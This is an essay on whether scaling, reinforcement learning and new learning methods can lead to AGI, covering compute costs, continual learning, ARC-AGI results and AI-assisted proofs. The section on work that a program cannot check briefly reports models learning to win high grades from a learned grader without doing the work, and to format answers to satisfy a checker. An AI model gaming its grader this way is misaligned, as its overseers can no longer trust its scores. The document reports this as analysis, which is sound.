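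RL can improve a model a great deal this way, as long as each advance lets the model occasionally succeed at something slightly harder. When the pretrained model shows no sign of a skill, RL has little to reinforce unless someone supplies examples or easier problems. These experiments also used small models and little RL by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI says in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that RL at larger scale has enabled models to do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of inference compute.

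### Are the gains too expensive to last?

Ord argues that RL has little room left to grow. In OpenAI's chart announcing o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, as a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

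Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 usually used 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one such step would take 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more RL compute. RL is inefficient partly because each attempt provides so little information. Marking a 10,000-token solution right or wrong provides at most one bit, while pretraining corrects the model at every token.

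Such poor returns were affordable at first, because when RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only about 9% to the total cost of training. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached parity by July 2025. Ord estimated that multiplying Grok 4's training a millionfold would take about five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that further gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he accepted that companies whose RL compute had not yet caught up with their pretraining compute might have room for about a hundredfold more RL. By his ratio, that would bring the same gain as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

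Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the 10,000-fold figure depends on slopes read from a few points on a chart whose compute figures OpenAI had removed. Better methods can also steepen the slope. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

Epoch AI also doubts that inference costs will stay high, because the cost of a given level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million tokens to reach a similar score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models that imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

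Falling prices make last year's abilities cheaper, but they don't make a new ability cheap when it first appears. Redwood Research has more direct evidence against Ord, from a comparison of what AI systems and people cost for the same tasks. Longer tasks cost more to do with AI, but they also take people longer, and the ratio of AI cost to human cost did not rise from one leading model to the next. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete with 50% success doubled about every three months.

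Ord was also writing when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and the loss of OpenAI's models has since fallen much faster. He may be right that RL will soon become expensive to scale, but AI companies can still scale other things besides longer reasoning.

The early gains from RL took little compute, which also bears on whether AGI requires ever more of it. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 as RL becomes a large part of the budget. But it also argues that the recent speedup is evidence that progress depends less on compute than people had thought. Another discovery like RL could speed up progress again, though nobody can predict when one will come.

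### Work that a program cannot check

RL has helped most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can grade millions of attempts without human help. A business plan is harder to grade because it may take a year to succeed or fail, and luck may decide the outcome. A company can train another model to grade such work, but the model in training may then learn to get high grades without doing the work well. A mild form of this occurs even in mathematics, where Jinkun Chen and colleagues attribute part of the quick early gain from RL to models learning to format answers as the checking program requires.

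Skills can carry over between similar tasks. The models that Khatri and colleagues trained on one set of mathematics problems also improved on AIME, and training on mathematics and code together improved performance on both. But when each training step used only a small batch of problems, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising while scores on problems like those used in training kept rising.

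All of these tests have right answers, and there is much less evidence about transfer to work without them, such as managing a team or deciding which research question is worth a year of work. Some transfer seems likely, because breaking a problem into parts and noticing contradictions are useful in almost any field. But Epoch AI reports that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to new fields, and companies would have less reason to do this if training in mathematics and code improved performance enough in other fields.

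Users also need a more reliable model when they cannot easily check its work. A programmer can test a program and restore the old version if the new one fails, but a patient who follows bad medical advice may not find out in time.

### Do tools explain the recent gains?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses rather than from larger models. He regards these as symbolic tools, which follow explicit rules, and sees their success as support for his view that neural networks need to be combined with such tools.

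Tools certainly help, but Marcus doesn't measure how much. To find out, researchers would have to run old and new models in both old and new harnesses, and even then they might not be able to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Suppose an old model completes 20% of its tasks in an old harness and 30% in a new one, while a new model completes 40% in the old harness and 80% in the new one. The new harness adds 10 percentage points for the old model and 40 for the new one, because the new model is better at using it. Using a harness well requires choosing which test to run and what to change when the test fails, and RL can train a model to do both.

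Some of the improvement did not come from tools. Khatri and colleagues' models improved at mathematics through RL while only writing out reasoning and answers, and the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has nothing to do with harnesses. Even if Marcus is right about the rest of the improvement, his explanation is weak evidence against current methods in the broad sense, which include tools. His more serious point is about how far the progress will spread. Formal verification is straightforward in mathematics and programming, but he expects it to help less with problems that can't be stated as precisely.

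## Can these systems learn quickly and keep learning?

A system that has practiced a task millions of times can be very good at it and still be a poor learner. People often confuse two learning abilities. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. Continual learning is learning lasting new things during use without losing old ones. A learner can have either ability without the other. For example, a student who has to read every chapter fifty times but never forgets it has poor sample efficiency but is good at continual learning. Today's models need enormous amounts of data during training and mostly stop learning once people start using them.

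### How much more data does a model need than a person?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares how much language people and AI models learn from. He assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 200 million words by adulthood. (A child who encounters only 1,300 words an hour would reach 100 million by the age of thirteen.) Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the adult's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel rounds the ratio up to nearly a million.

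Whether this is a fair comparison depends on what we count.

| What we count | Human total | A model with 10 trillion tokens has |
|---|---|---|
| Words one adult has met | 200 million | 50,000 times as much |
| One adult's sensory experience, high estimate | 100 billion tokens | 100 times as much |
| Words met by 1,000 adults who never read or heard the same thing | 200 billion | 50 times as much |

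The second row covers the objection that children also learn by looking, listening and touching. Patel replies that people who grow up blind or deaf miss much of this and are just as intelligent. That is a good reason to doubt that any one sense explains the gap. It doesn't rule out the senses taken together, because nobody grows up without any of them, and a blind child still finds out what happens when she drops a cup.

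The third row is an invented allowance for breadth, since no person learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, as a model does. Generous allowances for both breadth and sensory input could close the gap, so the lifetime totals are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

Others object that evolution gave humans the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store what a trained model stores, and has room only for good ways of learning. If he is right, evolution largely gave us a better way to learn, which the critics say models lack.

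It is more informative to compare how people and models pick up one additional skill, because both have had their general education by then. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. AI companies, by Patel's account, hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and grading rules, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each exercise. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if we add sixteen years of experience of how objects move, Patel reckons that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. (Teenagers with 20 hours' practice also crash more often than anyone would accept from a robot taxi, so the two have not quite learned the same thing.)

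Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps size alone could close the gap. Hoffmann's formula suggests otherwise. In a well-proportioned model, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty and could reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, given by

B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

The saving in text is therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

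This is 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Kim and colleagues extrapolate a similar limit of about fivefold. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula supports his conclusion for pretraining as laboratories do it now, but we can't use it to predict what another way of learning from text would achieve.

### Why a model stops learning after its release

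Companies normally freeze a model's parameters when they release it. One set of parameters can then serve millions of users, whereas giving each user a separate trillion-parameter copy would take about a terabyte of memory per copy. Safety tests are also easier to rely on if the model doesn't change after testing. And if conversations changed the shared parameters, one customer's secrets could appear in another customer's answers.

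New training also tends to damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both parameters, w₁ and w₂, equal 1. It has learned task A, in which the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2. In task B, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Training on B alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the error when its input is 0. The model now gets B right, but its answer to A is 4 instead of 2.

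With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the model would get both tasks right, and training that alternated between A and B would find those values. Laboratories can similarly limit forgetting by mixing old data with new, but they then have to repeat part of the old training each time they train on new data.

A released model can still learn within a session. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's instructions and its own earlier answers. Each layer of the network compares the current token with earlier tokens and draws information from the relevant ones, so a correction early in the session can change what the model writes much later without changing any parameter. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it needs far fewer examples than training does. Given two or three sentences containing an invented word, a model can usually use the word correctly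 in the next.

But what a model learns in context is lost when the session ends, unless someone saves it. Performance also tends to fall as the context window fills up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than its customers use. In the University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, mathematicians describe an assistant that kept suggesting for days that they return to a topic, although they had repeatedly told it to wait until they asked. In-context learning also depends on skills the model already has, because written instructions can tell it which skill to use but can't make up for one it lacks.

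### The case that AGI needs a better learner

Richard Sutton called LLMs a dead end in a September 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*. As the host, Dwarkesh Patel, restates the argument, LLMs cannot learn on the job however much they are scaled, so a new architecture is needed. On this argument, a system that learns continually would need no separate training phase and would make LLMs obsolete.

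The last step doesn't follow from the others, because a method for lasting learning might add to LLMs rather than replace them. Patel took this view in his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, arguing that imitating people and learning from experience complement each other.

Sutton has not softened his position. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about the company he and Javed founded, he objects even to the term "continual learning", because in his view there is no other kind. He estimates that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any system that tries to model it, so a system must keep correcting its approximations. This is a good argument that freezing a model limits it, though how much will vary a great deal between tasks such as proving theorems and running a shop.

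Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a milder position in 2025. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy put AGI about a decade away and compared AI agents to interns who mostly can't do the job yet because they lack intelligence and context. He was estimating how much work remained, not claiming that LLMs could never reach AGI. He spoke a year before the mathematical results that helped change Patel's mind.

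The most pessimistic version comes from *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then, according to the essay, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay assumes that a human professional has played for at most 23 years in total, equivalent to sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

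The arithmetic is right, since 60,000 divided by 23.3 is about 2,570, but the ratio greatly understates how much more practice AlphaStar had. A professional who had played eight hours a day for ten years would have 3.3 years of practice, which makes the ratio about 18,000. However, AlphaStar learned only one game, and it began without most of what a person knows about the world before first using a computer. The essay then treats 2,500 as the handicap of AI systems in general, which one game can't establish.

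The essay's point about opponents is better. AlphaStar's win rate eventually leveled off, and some top players guessed that the small group of Grandmasters had met it often enough to learn how to beat it. A frozen system can win a short match and lose a long series this way. The essay puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and an update the same month gave under 1 in 5,000 before the end of 2034. It based this confidence partly on the claim that no LLM had ever produced a correct and new idea in any field, but OpenAI's models have since solved open problems in mathematics.

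### Can compute make up for slow learning?

Slow learning may not matter much if a company pays for it only once. As Patel points out, a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, but an AI model can do this and then work for everyone. Spread over a billion sessions, a $500 million training run (about the estimate for Grok 4) adds 50 cents to the cost of each, a bargain for common tasks in law, accounting or programming.

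This works only where a model can get enough practice. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites and office software because the practice is hard to repeat, even though a program can easily check whether they ordered the right item. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task on separate copies of the code, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Companies have to build replicas of the websites, which takes a lot of labor, though AI systems may soon do it for them.

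Nobody can build a simulation of an election, a court case or a new business that is accurate enough to practice on. Each gives only one result, after months or years, and that result depends partly on luck. A system working in these fields therefore has to learn a lot from a few examples.

AI companies' spending suggests that they don't expect a humanlike learner immediately. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed to the firms that build environments where models practice using web browsers and Excel. He argued that training these skills in advance would be pointless if a system that could learn Excel on the job were close. This training could also be a sensible hedge, because the companies need something to sell in the meantime.

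Patel's forecast has since changed more than his view of the problem. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck, and early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He now thinks a slow learner can do well in some fields, including AI research, where researchers can measure whether a new training method works and repeat the experiment. Automated researchers could then discover how to build a faster learner.

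Patel and the forum essay disagree mainly about whether systems that need a lot of data to learn can do research. The essay argues that research changes too quickly for any system that cannot adapt to it from a little data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* is closer to Patel's view. It predicts that AI systems doing research will generalize less well than people and need more data, but will make up for some of this by running as many fast copies. It therefore expects data shortages to slow progress but not stop it.

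### Six months with one employer

Compute is a poor substitute for data that only one person can provide. Suppose an AI assistant works for an architect who runs a small firm. She likes to send clients short emails, unless they are worried about costs, in which case she prefers long, reassuring ones. She has never told anyone this and may not have noticed it. The assistant handles 200,000 tokens of messages and documents a day, and she corrects it three times a day. After six months, or 125 working days, it has seen 25 million tokens and 375 corrections.

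Patel spent over a hundred hours building small tools for producing his show, and complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that LLMs picked up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. A human assistant would probably have learned them in that many hours.

Optimists have suggested putting the whole six months into the context window. With a window of a million tokens, the architect's assistant would have room for five days. A longer window would help, but every added token takes more memory. If the server stores 100 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, the 25 million tokens from six months would take up 2.5 terabytes, more than the memory of thirty H100 chips, for one client. Patel also argues that people compress what they learn, and that this helps them generalize.

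Written notes take much less space. At 40 tokens each, notes on all 375 corrections would fit in 15,000 tokens. The difficulty is knowing what to write. In the first month the architect cuts an email in half, and the assistant notes that client emails should be short. In the second month she doubles the length of another, and the assistant notes the opposite. If it keeps only these two rules, it loses the evidence that would explain the difference. Saving both emails and looking for similar cases later would work better, but the assistant's search would then have to recognize that a client is worried even when the client never uses the word.

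The company could also update the assistant's parameters. Training on 375 corrections takes little compute, but training on them alone risks the kind of forgetting described above. Reinforcement learning would be harder still, because it needs many attempts at the same email and the architect will read only one. The company could train another model to imitate her judgments, but that model would have only the same 375 corrections to learn from.

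Frequent retraining would help indirectly. If the developer releases a better model in the fourth month, that model may immediately find the pattern in the old notes. It would still have to learn the architect's habits from the notes, because those habits would be a negligible part of its training data even if she agreed to share them.

Lessons shared among all copies of the model would help more with the rest of her work. Suppose a problem with building permits comes up once in 10,000 working days. One employee would meet it about once in 40 years, while a thousand copies would between them meet it every ten working days on average. If the developer can put what the copies learn back into one model, every customer benefits. Patel has acknowledged this advantage but expects diminishing returns. In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he doubts that the millionth AI consultant would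 see much that the others had missed. Assistants at other firms also can't learn this architect's taste.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, probably wouldn't count any of this as a lack of intelligence. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he said in November that the remaining gaps are domain-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. The architect's unwritten preferences are an example of domain-specific know-how. Wang and Patel may therefore agree about what the assistant can't yet do, but disagree about whether to call it a problem of learning or of supplying the right information.

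### Newer methods and how they have done

To find out whether the architect's assistant had learned anything, we would have to compare it with an identical assistant that had no memory. Continual Learning Bench, described by Snorkel AI, makes this comparison by running each system twice, once with what it has retained from earlier tasks and once without, and measuring the difference. Suppose one system scores 72 with memory and 70 without, and another scores 60 and 50. The second has learned more, because memory raised its score by 10 points rather than 2, even though the first performs better overall.

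When the benchmark launched, the best systems had a normalized gain of about 25%. Leaving earlier experience in the context window worked better than using more elaborate memory systems, one of which cost eight times as much and produced a third of the gain. These results suggest that memory software has not yet solved the problem, though they also show that models with fixed parameters can improve with experience.

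Some researchers are trying to make the context more compact. Radical Blog describes "cartridges", a method from a Stanford team led by Sabri Eyuboglu. The system trains a small memory module on a user's documents before any questions arrive. The main model can then load the module and answer without processing the documents again, which reduces the memory needed for a long context. In the architect's case, the company could keep one module for her and another for the next client, and neither would alter the shared model. It is unclear whether the module could absorb new corrections every day for six months, and whether it would find the pattern in the emails or only store them.

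Rewriting text helps stretch scarce pretraining data. It can also put the contents of a few documents into a trained model's parameters, but the model still needs a large amount of text to learn from a small source.

Sutton's 2025 proposal to change the learning process itself, *The Oak Architecture*, describes a system in which every component keeps learning. The system learns a separate step size for each parameter, which determines how far a single error can move it. In principle, this could protect parameters that hold reliable old knowledge while letting others change quickly. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an earlier algorithm from his group that keeps resetting a small share of little-used units in the network. Resetting units helps a network keep learning new things, but that alone doesn't guarantee that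 it will remember old ones. Oak is still only a design, and Sutton and Javed's goal of a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses, is very far from anything they have shown.

None of these results shows a frontier model changing its own parameters through months of real work while keeping its other skills. Some people at Anthropic expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With five weeks of that year left, Patel observed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 could solve famous math problems but still couldn't be his video editor.

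## Can they solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

A slow learner can still do well if new problems resemble old ones. Gary Marcus, François Chollet and other critics think LLMs succeed mainly this way, by recombining patterns from their training data, and fail when a problem differs too much from those patterns.

Marcus illustrated the objection in the 1990s with a small neural network. He trained it to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested it on an odd number such as 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A person would have guessed from a few examples that the rule was to copy every digit. The network had learned what to do with each digit separately, and none of its training examples had a 1 in the last place.

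Today's LLMs copy odd numbers without trouble, but the critics think that more training data has only widened the range of problems they can solve, not removed the limit. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concede that reasoning models can solve some new problems, but argue that the models do so reliably only where the pretraining data covers the field well and the answers can be checked. They say that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

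People also reason better about familiar things, so that contrast is too sharp. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most fail when the cards show letters and numbers, but most succeed when a rule with the same logical form is about who is old enough to drink beer. The disagreement is therefore about how much worse models get as problems become less familiar.

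### When is a problem new?

To test the objection, researchers need problems that were not in a model's training data. Outsiders cannot search that data, and even the company that holds it would struggle to confirm that a problem is absent, because it would have to look for every translated or reworded version.

It is also unclear how different a problem has to be from the training problems to count as new. At a fine enough level, all human discoveries are recombinations too. Every proof, for example, combines familiar steps. If critics dismiss results as recombination at that level, no result could refute them, so they have to say in advance which combinations models can't produce.

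The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has a practical rule for judging whether two of its puzzle games are too similar. According to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they probably are if one program can play both and is no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. Two games that each need a 200-line program would fail this test if a single 200-line program could play both. This is a sensible way to compare two games, but comparing a game with everything a model was trained on would require access to the training data.

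A model's builders can also prepare it for a type of problem without having seen the test, by training it on checked solutions to millions of similar puzzles generated by a model. The foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those colors for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned them.

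### Apple's longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles that grew longer while the rules stayed the same, which avoided the question of novelty. One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Someone who knows the method can solve the puzzle with any number of discs. The reasoning models of early 2025 solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their success rate fell to zero. As they approached that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more.

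Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, the answer would be about 330,000 tokens long, five times what the models were allowed to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When a critic asked models for a program that would print the moves, they could write one.

The length limit can't fully explain the failures, because the models also failed at ten discs, which would need only about 10,000 tokens. But failing at a long puzzle doesn't show that a model lacks the method. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish ten discs only 36% of the time, and fifteen discs practically never. In a retest later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings. Models then solved crossings with over 100 pairs of travelers, but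 still had trouble with the disc puzzle at around eight discs. All of these models are now well over a year old, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging current systems.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test what he thinks LLMs lack. The first, from 2019, consists of puzzles on colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The test taker sees about three examples of an input grid and its output, works out the rule, and draws the output for a new input. In a simple puzzle, the input might contain several shapes and the output only the largest. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or any knowledge that a four-year-old wouldn't have. A puzzle takes people about 30 seconds, and the two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%.

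ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning. A small key in one corner might show which color to give a shape based on how many holes it has. These puzzles take people about five minutes each, and at least two untrained people solved each one.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

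The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who have never seen the game:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that cleared the first three levels with twice as many actions as a person and then got stuck would score 10%.

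| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 20% | | |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | | |
| 2025 | Contest winner | | 24% | |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a special harness | | 54% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | | 62.7% or 99.9% |

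The winning program in 2020 searched blindly through combinations of simple operations. Larger language models gained little on the first benchmark for years, and the foundation reports that models without long reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. This is good evidence against the idea that pretraining alone is enough. Large gains came with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3.

Some very small networks have also done surprisingly well, so part of what these puzzles measure doesn't require scale. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that trains from scratch on each puzzle's examples for about 20 minutes and solves 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 set. Another network, with 7 million parameters, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

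When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It left out games that fewer than two finished. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given how the foundation chose the games.

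### How models failed in the spring

The first failures on ARC-AGI-3 fitted the critics' account well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen the other key dip paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 played an unfamiliar game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, the old arcade game.

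A model could also clear a level while misinterpreting the game's rules. Opus cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions while treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The second level required it to push objects and match their shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Within four months, GPT-6 Astra was playing such games well. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. For example, it listed in order which mechanisms to lengthen and which to shorten. The failures in the spring were therefore due to weaknesses in particular models, not a limit of the method.

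### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives Astra's best results as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The scores differ because the harnesses preserve different information between moves. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, and condenses the history when it grows too long.

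OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The article also rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. But the headline goes too far, because most of the difference between the two models' scores must come from the models themselves. With settings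 much like the Adapter's, Sol reached only 38.3%, and on easier games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet allows general settings that any customer can use, but rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it. This distinction matters because a harness can raise a model's score on one game without helping it on another. In one experiment, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

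By that standard, the 99.9% figure better measures whether Astra can handle unfamiliar games, because the Adapter contains nothing about the games and human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies, and it also shows how much Astra depends on having its memory managed for it.

With the Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI, and it admits it was wrong. But Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

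ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### How much had they practiced?

The score also leaves out how much practice a system had before the test, which Chollet's own definition of intelligence includes. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken in the game. A model that trained on a million similar games and a person who has played a few dozen would get the same score for the same number of moves. Outsiders don't know how many such games Astra or its rivals have played. The private games use largely different mechanics from the public ones, so memorizing the public games would not have been enough. But training on many games of the same kind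 could have helped a lot.

Evidence from another benchmark suggests that it did help Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did about as well as two models it had clearly beaten or been expected to beat. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

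This is exactly the pattern the critics predict, in a model from July 2026. But the evidence comes mainly from a single game, and Ning cannot see Anthropic's training data. Running Astra on Witness would be a better test of whether the weakness remains.

### New mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid part of the difficulty, because no training set can contain a proof that nobody has found, though it could contain somebody's unpublished progress towards one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly using 10,000 AI agents. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken the same route that he and Levent Alpöge had been following with AI tools. Others accused the company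 of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, but OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing. In late November, mathematicians still described the proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, the collection includes solutions to hundreds of previously unsolved problems and partial progress on others. It is hard to dismiss this many results as luck, but their number doesn't show how difficult or original each one is.

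The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, which is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis implies a strict limit on how large such errors can get, however far you count. On November 20, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, and published the proof as Lean code.

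A computer check can still mislead if the code states the wrong theorem or relies on a hidden assumption. Here the theorem's wording was independent of Alpöge and Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, and separate programs then checked the proof, which was about 17 million lines long. On November 21, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly certified the result, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certification covers the original hypothesis but not the generalized version that Alpöge also claims.

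People outside those organizations have also checked the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Bloomberg that he had verified it on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians (Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, thezvi reports, which should at least make it easier to study.

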